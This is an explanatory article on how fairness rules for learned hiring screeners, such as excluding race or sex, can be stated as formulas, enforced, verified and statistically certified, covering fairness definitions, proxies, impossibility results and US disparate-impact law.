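# Formal constraints on learned models: specifying, enforcing and verifying rules such as the exclusion of protected attributes in hiring

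## What is a constraint on a learned model, and what would count as a guarantee?

A learned model is a function that gets its parameters from training on data. Lenders use such models to approve loans, and employers use them to rank job applications. Both must follow some rules regardless of the patterns in the data. The best known is that race and sex must not count. A formal constraint on a learned model is such a rule stated mathematically, precisely enough that any given model either satisfies it or does not. Researchers study how to state these constraints, make a model satisfy them, and check that it does. Their work draws on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves theorems about programs and circuits, and on the statistical study of discrimination.

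### A hiring screener

Suppose an employer receives more applications than its recruiters can read, so it installs a screener. The screener takes a list of numbers about one applicant, called features: years of experience, a test result and a code for the degree. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, and applicants who score above a threshold, say 0.5, get an interview.

A programmer could write a hiring screener by hand. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) opens with a program of a few lines that offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience, and rejects everyone else. A reader can quickly see that it doesn't use the applicant's sex, because its only inputs are college ranking and years of experience. If the programmer had added a line that gave men a bonus, a reviewer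 could find it and delete it.

A trained screener has no such line. Its developers choose a general form of function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect past applications and recruiters' decisions on them. They then define a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores match those decisions. Under one common choice, an applicant whom recruiters invited adds 0.11 to the total loss if the model gives a score of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average loss, regardless of anyone's reasons for a decision. If past recruiters favoured men, and something in the features indicates sex, parameters that reproduce that preference fit the past decisions better than parameters that don't.

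Much of the work on proofs concerns ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies the function max(0, x), which replaces negative results with zero, before passing the results to the next layer. The whole function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, which makes exact analysis possible in principle.

Even a small neural network can be hard to understand from its weights. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two ReLU networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, 0 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has thirteen parameters, including weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97, and what it computes is much less clear. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so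 it seems to return roughly the larger input. But for (−5, −3), all three hidden units output zero, and the network returns its constant term, 0.07, although the larger input is −3.

### From the rule to the system in use

A specification is a precise statement of what a model must or must not do. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verification tools typically expect the form "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the model, P defines the inputs the rule covers and Q defines the acceptable outputs. An input that satisfies P but whose output fails Q is a counterexample.

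Nobody can specify a hiring screener completely, because that would require writing down what makes a good hire. Bollig makes the same point about pictures of cats and dogs, where anyone who could write the definition would probably not need the network. But a formula can express some narrower rules, and Bollig's examples include the rule that sensitive features must not change a decision. Such a rule is a constraint if it must hold even when it reduces accuracy, and a preference if the developer may trade it for a better fit.

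Constraints in hiring mostly concern protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability that the law forbids certain decisions to depend on. These constraints would be easy to enforce if the other features carried no information about protected attributes. A permitted input that does carry such information, alone or in combination with others, is a proxy. Bastani and colleagues apply their few-line program to an imaginary pool of applicants in which men average 15 years of experience and women average 10. The spread of experience and the distribution of colleges are the same for both sexes. The program offers jobs to about 98% of the men and 84% of the women, although sex is not one of its inputs.

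Whether the program has broken the rule depends on the formula used to express it. The gap between the rule people intend and the formula that stands in for it is the first of three in which a rule can get lost. An American guideline, the 80% rule, compares the rates at which employers select members of different groups. The women's rate here is 0.86 of the men's, so the program passes. If the experience requirement rises from five years to ten, the ratio drops to 0.61 and the program clearly fails. If the formula requires only that the output stay the same when the applicant's sex changes, both versions pass trivially, because sex is not an input.

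A formula can also be much stricter than intended. Requiring that similar applicants get the same decision can force a model to give everyone the same decision, because a chain of small changes can turn any applicant into any other, and no small change may alter the decision. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out this problem for classifiers in general and use formulas that allow small changes in the scores or treat inputs near the decision boundary differently.

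The second gap lies between the formula and the trained model. Training lowers the average error on past applicants, but a constraint must also hold for people who have never applied. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn such a property from data alone. Developers can add the rule to the training objective, but the version suited to training often differs from the one a verifier checks, and researchers have found mismatches even for simple properties.

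A proof about the model that was checked does not by itself guarantee anything about the system that handles applications. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which the two can differ. Developers usually export a model to a different format before checking it, and the exported copy can lack some of the original's behaviour. Most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. The check may not cover the full workflow. Bugs in data preparation can also leave a certificate valid for a different computation from the one the system runs.

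Developers may store a yes-or-no answer as 1.0 or 0.0, but to save time a verifier commonly allows every value in between, such as 0.97. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a proof can then fail on meaningless values. For a screener with a few dozen features, errors in data preparation are probably a bigger worry than rounding, which matters mainly for applicants right at the threshold. The employer can also move the threshold, and a proof that sex never changes the decision at 0.5 does not apply at 0.6.

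### Tests, statistical certificates and proofs

A test on examples is the weakest evidence that a model obeys a rule. Tests are easy to run and good at finding violations, but a clean result covers only the examples in the test. Bollig's second network would pass a test on any of the three positive pairs above, given a little tolerance. The evidence is weaker still if the model's owner can anticipate the examples. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes attacks that make unfair models look fair to an auditor who certifies a property on a fixed data set. It proposes certifying the property on the distribution from which the data come.

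A claim about a distribution needs a statistical certificate, a bound on how often something happens among inputs from a stated source, true with a stated confidence. Take the selection rate for women, the share p of women in the applicant pool whom the screener would pass. An auditor draws n women at random from the pool, runs the screener on each, and observes a share p̂. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error:

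Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2e^(−2nε²)

To get within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, set ε = 0.02 and require that 2e^(−2nε²) be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689 / 0.0008 ≈ 4,611.1

so the auditor needs 4,612 applicants. The size of the model does not appear in the calculation, and the auditor never has to look inside it. Confidence turns out to be cheap and precision dear. Cutting the risk of error from one in twenty to one in ten billion raises the sample to about 29,600, whereas merely halving the margin to 1 point, at the old 95%, already takes 18,445.

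This is why sampling scales so well. Bastani and colleagues checked a fairness rule on a network with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with a one-in-ten-billion risk of error, whereas the largest network in an earlier tool's benchmark had 37 parameters. Their method keeps drawing samples until the answer is clear. The plain Hoeffding inequality doesn't cover this, because an auditor who checks the result after every applicant and chooses when to stop has many chances to be wrong. They therefore use a version of the inequality that allows for repeated checks. Their program may still never finish if the rule only just holds.

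Comparing two rates also involves more uncertainty than estimating one, because each rate has its own error. If the auditor observes that 50% of men and 42% of women pass, the ratio is 0.84 and the screener seems to satisfy the 80% rule. But if each estimate is off by 2 points, the true rates could be 52% and 40%, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

The sample of 4,612 applicants cannot show how the screener treats rare ones. Suppose it mishandles a kind of applicant who makes up one in 10,000 of the pool. The sample has a 63% chance of containing none of them, and the certificate would still be correct, because so small a group cannot shift the overall rate by 2 points. The number also does not hold when the mix of applicants changes. If next year's women average 7 years of experience instead of 10, the few-line program's ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.68, even though the program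 is unchanged. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on the reliability of AI agents, includes this limit in its definition of a certificate, which must name the distribution and model version it is based on and applies only to them.

A proof covers every input in a stated set, however rare. The set might contain all applicants with 0 to 50 years of experience and test results from 0 to 100, in every combination. A verifier is a program that tries to find such a proof or a counterexample. The proof still holds if the applicant pool changes, provided that new applicants stay inside the set. Finding a proof takes computing time, and the proof must also cover people who could not exist. A single counterexample rules out a proof for the whole set, even if it involves a 20-year-old with 40 years of experience.

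Some tools prove a partial guarantee. *FairQuant* (2024) computes a proven lower bound on the share of inputs that a network treats fairly, for instance at least 80%. This is a share of possible inputs, so if applicants are concentrated in the remaining 20%, the bound guarantees little about how the network treats them.

A guarantee can be a statistical certificate or a proof, and either holds only within its stated scope. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches to AI safety in general, which require a world model as well as a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world outside it. A rule about who ends up employed would need one because it concerns the consequences of a screener's scores, but a rule about the scores themselves can do without it.

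### One run or two

"No applicant without a nursing licence scores above the threshold" is a rule about one run of the model at a time, so a single offending applicant refutes it. Attribute invariance, the property that changing only the protected attribute leaves the output unchanged, is a rule about two runs. A woman's score of 0.48 is not evidence for or against it until somebody runs the same application again with the sex changed. Bollig writes the rule with two inputs: for all x and x′ in the stated set that agree on every non-sensitive feature, the model must assign the same class.

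Computer security used this kind of rule long before hiring did. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) coined the term "hyperproperty" for rules that relate several runs of a system. One of their examples is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with secret clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. The hiring requirement is much the same, with the applicant's sex in place of the secret commands and the hiring decision in place of the observation.

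Standard verifiers check properties of a single run of a network. The usual way to compare two applicants is to join two copies of the network into one larger network, so that the pair becomes a single input. *CertiFair* (2022) applies this method to fairness. For years users had to merge the model files themselves, because version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language for writing verification queries, could refer to only one network, used once. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the file being verified was then no longer the file in use. Their new version lets a user declare a second network equal to the first, and the verifier can reuse what it has worked out about one copy when it analyses the other.

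Demographic parity requires that groups have equal selection rates. No single pair of applicants can refute it, and proving it requires a description of the applicant pool as well as of the screener. Clarkson and Schneider describe a similar constraint in service contracts, a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's executions. One slow response does not show that the limit has been broken, because the rest may be fast.

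## What can "do not use race or sex" mean as a formula?

An employer that tells its developers not to use race or sex could mean any of about eight things, and a screener can satisfy some of them while violating others. In the formulas, A is the protected attribute and X is the set of remaining features. Ŷ is the screener's decision, 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. Y is what the screener tries to predict, 1 if the applicant is qualified, meaning they would do the job well, and 0 otherwise. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that gets an interview. Most of the examples use men and women, but the formulas work for any groups.

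### Rules about the inputs

Taken literally, the instruction means that the decision must be a function of X alone, Ŷ = f(X), where X excludes the protected attribute A. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this fairness through unawareness. Its best-known weakness is proxies, and the next section gives the evidence. It can also fail because the same feature can mean different things in different groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and whose weaker ones go into finance, while the majority does the opposite. A firm that looks for talent among finance students will pick the wrong members of the minority because it ignores group membership.

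Attribute invariance requires that f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and every pair of values a and a′ of the protected attribute A. A model that does not receive A satisfies this, and so does a network that receives A and multiplies it by zero.

A model that breaks this rule can be fairer than one that follows it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to drive red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone therefore overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race removes the overcharge, because it subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race. Two customers with identical red cars then pay different premiums if their races differ, which invariance forbids.

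### Rules about selection rates and errors

As a formula, demographic parity (also called statistical parity) is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer can satisfy it by interviewing the best men and a more or less random set of women at the same rate. This can happen without malice if the employer has little data on women. Second, when a larger share of one group is qualified, parity rules out even a perfect screener. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version of the first problem, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to build a case against choosing more of them later.

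Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pass rate among qualified applicants (the true-positive rate) and the same pass rate among unqualified applicants (the false-positive rate). A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition on qualified applicants. A perfect screener always satisfies equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues count as an advantage.

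It becomes a weakness when Y is wrong. Employers rarely know who would have done the job well, so developers may use past recruiters' decisions as Y. Suppose those recruiters rejected 100 of 250 qualified women. A screener that copies them perfectly has a measured true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 for both sexes, and it repeats all 100 rejections. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol.

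Equal precision turns the condition around and looks at the people who passed:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this predictive parity and distinguishes it from calibration, which requires that applicants with the same score s be equally likely to be qualified whatever their group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1). *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, in which the score must also equal the proportion of applicants with that score who are qualified. For example, 30% of the men who score 0.3 must be qualified, and so must 30% of the women who score 0.3.

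An employer can satisfy either rule and still pass few or no women. A screener that passes 200 qualified and 50 unqualified men, but only four qualified women and one unqualified woman, has a precision of 0.8 for both sexes. If 30% of women applicants are qualified, a screener that gives every woman a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated for women, but it rejects them all if the threshold is 0.5.

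### Equal error rates against equal precision

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of the men and 150 of the women are qualified. The screener satisfies equalized odds, with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 for both sexes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 200 of 250 | 120 of 150 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 50 of 250 | 70 of 350 |
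| Precision | 200/250 = 0.80 | 120/190 = 0.63 |
| Selection rate | 250/500 = 50% | 190/500 = 38% |

Precision differs because the women's group contains more unqualified people, so the same false-positive rate produces more false positives there. The selection rates also differ, with a ratio of 0.76.

The developers could try to raise the women's precision to 0.80. If they keep the true-positive rate at 0.8, 120 qualified women pass, so at most 30 unqualified women can pass. The women's false-positive rate then falls to 30/350, or about 0.09, less than half the men's, and the ratio of selection rates drops to 0.60. If they keep the false-positive rate at 0.2 instead, 70 unqualified women pass, and a precision of 0.80 would require 280 qualified women to pass, but only 150 applied.

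Chouldechova puts the relationship in one equation. Write p for the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a screener has the same precision in two groups with different base rates, it cannot also have the same false-positive and false-negative rates in both. The one practical exception is a screener that never passes an unqualified applicant. Its precision is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in every group, and it can miss the same share of qualified people in each.

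The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns scores and closes that escape. It has three conditions:

- within each group, scores are calibrated in the strict sense;
- qualified people have the same average score in both groups;
- unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together in only two cases: the features allow perfect prediction, or the groups have equal base rates.

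The numbers above show why. Suppose that, in both sexes, qualified applicants have an average score of q and unqualified applicants an average score of u. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of qualified people in each group. For men this gives 250q + 250u = 250, so q + u = 1. For women it gives 150q + 350u = 150, so 3q + 7u = 3. The only solution is q = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. If 250 women had been qualified, the two equations would have been the same, and imperfect scores could have satisfied both.

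Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the three conditions can hold even approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of scoring, so it applies to human recruiters too.

Demographic parity, which is not one of the three conditions, also conflicts with them here. A perfect screener would pass 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To interview 250 women, the employer has to include at least 100 unqualified women, which limits precision for women to at most 0.60.

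This work responds to a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, answered that high-risk labels were equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova confirms both findings. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk labels were equally accurate for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

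### Rules about similar people, causes and proxies

Dwork and colleagues compare individuals instead of groups. Their rule is that similar people must receive similar treatment, which they write as a Lipschitz condition, a cap on how fast a function may change:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how much applicants x and y differ for the purposes of this job. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which x receives each outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference in the chance of an interview. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Because the rule limits chances rather than yes-or-no decisions, a chain of similar applicants need not all get the same result. *Machine learning fairness notions (2020)*, a survey, describes the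 rule as a generalisation of attribute invariance (which it calls causal discrimination).

Whether a screener meets the condition depends on how d is defined. Suppose d is the difference in years of experience divided by 50. In the applicant pool of the previous section, men averaged 15 years and women 10, with the same spread. Each woman can be paired with a man who has five more years of experience, a distance of 0.1, so a theorem of Dwork and colleagues implies that any screener meeting the condition has selection rates for men and women within 10 percentage points of each other. The few-line program had a gap of 14 points, so it breaks the condition.

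If the distance puts most of a minority far from the majority, the rule protects that minority much less. Dwork and colleagues point out that a hostile company could then offer nearly the whole minority bad terms without breaking the rule. They want the distance to be public and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it. But they say that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the hardest parts of their approach.

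Kusner and colleagues ask what would have happened to the same person in another group. Their criterion, counterfactual fairness, is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other group a′. U stands for background factors that nothing in the data causes, such as a driver's aggressiveness, and A←a′ means that the attribute is set to a′. Calculating the right-hand side takes a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises, and three steps. The first infers the person's U from what the data show. The second replaces the attribute with a′. The third recomputes every feature that depends on it, and then the decision. In the insurance example, a customer assigned to the other race might have bought a blue car, and the premium must not change as a result. The regression on colour and race passes, and the price based on colour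 alone does not.

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only features that the attribute does not influence, but this can be too strict. If sex affects who trains as a nurse, a hospital may be unable to consider whether applicants have a nursing licence, because a woman who has one might never have obtained it had she been born male.

If group membership has no hidden common cause with the other variables, a screener built in this simplest way also satisfies demographic parity. Some researchers have claimed that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically the same. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. A screener can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, if it interviews the best men and randomly chosen women at equal rates, a strong woman's chances would change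 if she were a man.

Path-specific criteria deal with the nursing licence by allowing the attribute to act through some features and forbidding it to act through others. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, apply this to AI systems that score résumés. They split the total effect of an attribute on the average score into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through B + effect through R

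The direct effect is the change in the average score if sex changed but every intermediate feature stayed the same. B contains job-relevant qualifications, here education and work experience, and R contains name and address. A disparity that arises through B may be lawful, whereas one that arises through R is a form of redlining, which means excluding people by where they live. The weak point is how features are sorted into B and R. If earlier employers refused to hire women, the effect of that discrimination on women's work experience falls under B and is permitted under the criterion. Yu and colleagues describe their sorting as one plausible choice among several.

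Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the program. They say that it makes proxy use of a protected attribute Z if some intermediate result W in the calculation is strongly associated with Z and also influences the output. They measure the association as

1 − (H(W | Z) + H(Z | W)) / H(W, Z) ≥ ε

where H(W | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about W once Z is known, and H(W, Z) is the total uncertainty about both. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an unrelated quantity. Influence is the chance that the output changes when W takes the value it has for another randomly chosen person, and it must exceed a second threshold, δ.

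Examining how a program reaches its decisions can reveal a use of race that comparing selection rates would miss. In one example from Datta and colleagues, a bank accepts people from white neighbourhoods who are keen on a loan, and people from black neighbourhoods who are not. If half of each group is keen, the bank accepts half of each, and demographic parity holds. But the program computes each applicant's probable race as an intermediate step and uses it in the decision. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can have all four properties they consider natural. One is that replacing an input with a calculation that reproduces it should not affect whether there is proxy use. They therefore define proxy use by the program's text, so two programs with identical outputs can differ in proxy use.

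Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use also covers harmless cases. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a gym that uses a customer's choice of changing room to predict which exit the customer will want. The changing room reveals the customer's sex perfectly and influences the prediction, but calling this discrimination seems odd. Datta and colleagues leave such cases to what they call a normative judgment oracle, in practice a person who decides whether a proxy use is acceptable.

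Tschantz doubts that any definition of proxy discrimination is adequate. He finds several recurring elements in earlier definitions: the feature can predict the attribute, the model uses the feature, the model does not use the attribute itself, and the decisions end up associated with the attribute. Other elements concern causes, such as whether the model uses the feature because it predicts the attribute. He finds no subset of these elements that is clearly necessary and sufficient, and argues that a precise definition would either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. If he is right, "no proxies" is not a usable specification by itself, and an employer has to say which elements it means to prevent.

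### What a checker needs to know

The formulas call for different information.

| Rule | What a check requires |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | The list of inputs |
| Attribute invariance | The model and the set of possible inputs |
| Demographic parity | Decisions and group membership for a sample of applicants |
| Equalized odds, equal precision, calibration | The same, plus who was in fact qualified |
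| Similar treatment | The model and an agreed distance between applicants |
| Counterfactual and path-specific criteria | A causal model of how the attribute affects the features |
| Proxy use | The program's text and a sample with group membership |

Only the first two rows require neither data about real applicants nor a judgment about what makes people similar. Attribute invariance in particular is simply a property of a function, so it is suited to formal verification.

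The outcome-based rules are hard to check. An employer can estimate precision if it hires the people who pass and tracks how they perform. But error rates also depend on how many qualified people the screener rejected, which the employer can't observe.

Hardt and colleagues construct two lending scenarios. In one, the best predictor adds a correction for the applicant's group to a feature such as financial history. In the other, it uses only income, which differs between the groups. The scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so even with complete records, no test on those three quantities can distinguish profiling by group from the ordinary use of income. Examining the features as well helps little without assumptions about what causes what.

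### The legal concepts

Disparate treatment is one of two kinds of employment discrimination in American law, and Datta and colleagues summarise it as the intentional and direct use of a protected class for a prohibited purpose. Attribute invariance is the nearest formula, since both concern whether the attribute itself changed the decision. But the formula leaves out intent. A screener can be invariant to race even if the employer deliberately uses postcodes to keep out black applicants, and some legal scholars whom Tschantz discusses would still call that disparate treatment.

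Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. A claim starts by comparing outcomes, much as demographic parity does. The employer can then answer that the disparity comes from job-related criteria that the business needs. Yu and colleagues treat this defence as a question about causal paths and base their B and R on it.

The four-fifths rule, also called the 80% rule, is a rough test for the opening comparison. It flags a practice when one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 of the highest group's:

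P(Ŷ = 1 | A = group) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = highest group) < 0.8

This is demographic parity with a tolerance. The example screener fails with a ratio of 0.76, and ten more interviews for women would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80. Because the rule uses a ratio, it can flag a gap of 1 percentage point, between 2% and 1%, and pass one of 19 points, between 100% and 81%.

The rule's legal standing has become uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal employment agency's reading of disparate impact, including the guidelines that contain the rule, is unconstitutional. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for disparate impact will survive even if the guidelines are eliminated.

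### The dispute over which reading is right

Supporters of blind procedures object to outcome rules because an employer may have to look at race to satisfy them. The Federal Trade Commission made this argument when it stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, saying that such liability effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

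The objection has some mathematical support. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by adjusting a trained model, and their method generally applies a different threshold to each group. Two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions because of their race, which violates attribute invariance. But an employer has other options. Tschantz mentions methods that use the protected attribute during training but not when the model makes decisions. The employer can also drop a requirement that the job doesn't need.

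Job seekers seem to prefer hiring algorithms that are blind to demographics. In *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024) asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine applying for a job where the hiring algorithm was described in one of four ways. People rated the blind algorithm as procedurally fairest and were more motivated to apply to companies that used it. Demographic parity and equal opportunity brought no such benefit. The result contradicted earlier theoretical work by some of the same researchers, which had predicted that blindness would seem the least fair of the three. But the result does not show that blind algorithms are fair, and Morse and colleagues note that they can still discriminate because other variables can carry the same information.

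The main objection to blindness is that a proxy can produce the outcomes that discrimination law exists to prevent, so leaving out the applicant's race makes little difference. Several of the scholars whom Tschantz surveys make this argument. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education (2020)* reports that other critics compare blindness to colour-blindness as a racial ideology.

The case for equal selection rates, or demographic parity, often rests on doubts about the measure of merit. Dwork and colleagues describe one philosophy behind affirmative action, according to which test results and similar measures miss potential that people had no chance to develop. On this view, it is more appropriate to compare the strongest members of a disadvantaged group with the strongest members of the other group. Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside for criminal justice but considers it well suited to employment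 and admissions. The standard objection is that parity does not ensure that the employer picks the right people from each group. Dwork and colleagues answer with a rule that requires both parity between groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group.

Those who prefer equal error rates also make an argument about incentives. Hardt and colleagues say that under equalized odds, an employer whose data predict women's performance badly loses accuracy, and so has a reason to collect better data. But equal error rates also create an incentive to treat men and women differently. In the worked example, a man who passes has an 80% chance of being qualified and a woman who passes has a 63% chance, so a recruiter who learns this has a reason to assess the women again, more strictly. Kleinberg and colleagues defend calibration on the ground that a decision-maker should have no reason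 to treat people with the same score differently.

Kusner and colleagues argue that if belonging to a group causes people to do worse on Y, then Y is the wrong target, and the model should predict only the part of Y that group membership did not cause. The conflict between equalizing error rates and equalizing precision then disappears, because the new target has the same base rate in every group. This approach requires a causal model whose assumptions the data alone cannot confirm.

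Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the figure of 150 qualified women is accurate, which cannot be determined from the thousand applications. If it is accurate, equal selection rates mean interviewing unqualified people or turning away qualified ones. If it reflects what past recruiters thought of women, equalized odds and equal precision both measure agreement with those recruiters, and a screener can score perfectly on both by repeating their decisions.

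## Why does deleting the protected attribute not remove its influence?

An employer that deletes the column for sex still has other columns whose values differ between men and women. Each may reveal little about an applicant's sex, but a model can combine them. This is called redundant encoding, because the remaining columns together contain the information in the deleted one.

### How weak clues add up

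Suppose half the applicants are men and half are women, and the application form has five yes-or-no items, such as whether the applicant played football at school. For each item, 70% of men and 30% of women answer yes. The items are independent within each sex, so a man who answers yes to one is no more likely than other men to answer yes to another. If someone looks at one item and guesses that applicants who answered yes are men and those who answered no are women, they will be right 70% of the time.

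A better method is to count the yeses and guess "man" if there are at least three. For a man, the chance of a correct guess is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The chance is the same for a woman by symmetry, so the count identifies the sex of 84% of applicants correctly. With fifteen such items, it is right for 95%, and deleting one of them only lowers this to 94%. The guess is nearly certain for some individuals. Each yes multiplies the odds that the applicant is a man by 7/3, so five yeses out of five make the odds about 69 to 1.

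Real features overlap, so together they reveal less about an applicant's sex than independent features would. If everyone gives the same answer to all five items, the five together predict sex no better than one. But a résumé contains far more than five items, and some of them divide the sexes more sharply than 70/30.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so equal weights on the five items produce the count without anyone having to program it.

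### Why training uses the clues

A model can contain this information without using it, and whether it uses it depends on the past decisions it learns from. Suppose recruiters rated earlier applicants out of 100 and gave men 10 points more than equally qualified women. The five items have nothing to do with the job, and the recruiters ignored them. A linear regression that includes sex adds 10 points for men and gives the items no weight. When sex is left out, the regression fits the ratings better by using the items to account for some of the men's extra points, so it gives each item a weight of 2.4 points. Men's predicted ratings are then 4.9 points higher than women's on average. With one item the gap would be 1.6 points, and with fifteen it would be 7.4.

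Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For linear regression, the gap between men's and women's average predictions follows a simple rule:

gap without sex = gap with sex − γ(1 − R²)

Here γ is the number of points the full model adds for being a man, and R² is the share of the variation in sex that the other features explain, which is 0.49 for the five items. If γ is zero, the items get no weight, however well they predict sex. If γ is positive, deleting sex narrows the gap, but the better the other features predict sex, the less the gap narrows.

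Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, propose detecting such stand-ins by comparing how a blind model and the full model rank applicants of the same sex. They treat any reversal as a sign of latent discrimination. For example, a blind model that rewards football will rank a man who played above a slightly better qualified man who did not.

Their remedy is to train the full model with sex as a feature, then enter the same sex for everyone when scoring applicants and adjust the threshold to make the decisions as accurate as possible. In the example, the items keep their weight of zero and the gap of 4.9 points disappears. The method's guarantee requires that the other features combine into a single number before sex comes in, as they do in logistic regression. A neural network that weighs experience differently for men and women may not meet this condition.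 The method also assumes that the full model ranks people correctly within each sex.

### When blindness makes outcomes worse

If γ is negative, deleting sex widens the gap. This happens when women did better than men with the same recorded features, usually because a feature means something different for each sex.

*Ignorance isn't bliss*, an article by Reid and O'Callaghan for the Gradient Institute, simulates hiring with invented applicants who have two features, sex and experience. The model predicts whom the company hired. Women have less experience on average, which in real life might reflect long parental leave, and many suitable women have less experience than suitable men. A logistic regression that uses both features therefore gives a man a lower score than a woman with the same experience. Women make up about 34% of the applicants and 27% of the people this model selects.

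When Reid and O'Callaghan delete the sex attribute and retrain the model, women's share of those selected falls to 17% and accuracy falls from 77% to 74%. If a woman with six years of experience is as suitable as a man with nine, a single cut-off at eight years admits men who are not quite suitable and rejects suitable women.

Training with sex and then masking it would not help here, because a model that can distinguish applicants only by experience ranks them by experience, whatever weight it gives that feature. Reid and O'Callaghan chose the numbers, so their simulation proves that blindness to sex can do harm but does not show how often. They say that deleting the attribute may make outcomes fairer in other data.

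### The case for unawareness

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that researchers have dismissed blindness to protected attributes too quickly. Model multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate on the same data and still treat people differently. If one of them produces a smaller gap between groups, accuracy is no reason to prefer the others.

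Models with nearly the same accuracy can make different decisions about applicants near the threshold. If an applicant has a 52% chance of being qualified, accepting them is right 52% of the time and rejecting them is right 48% of the time, so reversing the decision barely lowers expected accuracy. Even if every applicant's chance is at least 5 percentage points away from 50%, a model can differ from the most accurate one on up to 10% of applicants while losing only 1 percentage point of accuracy.

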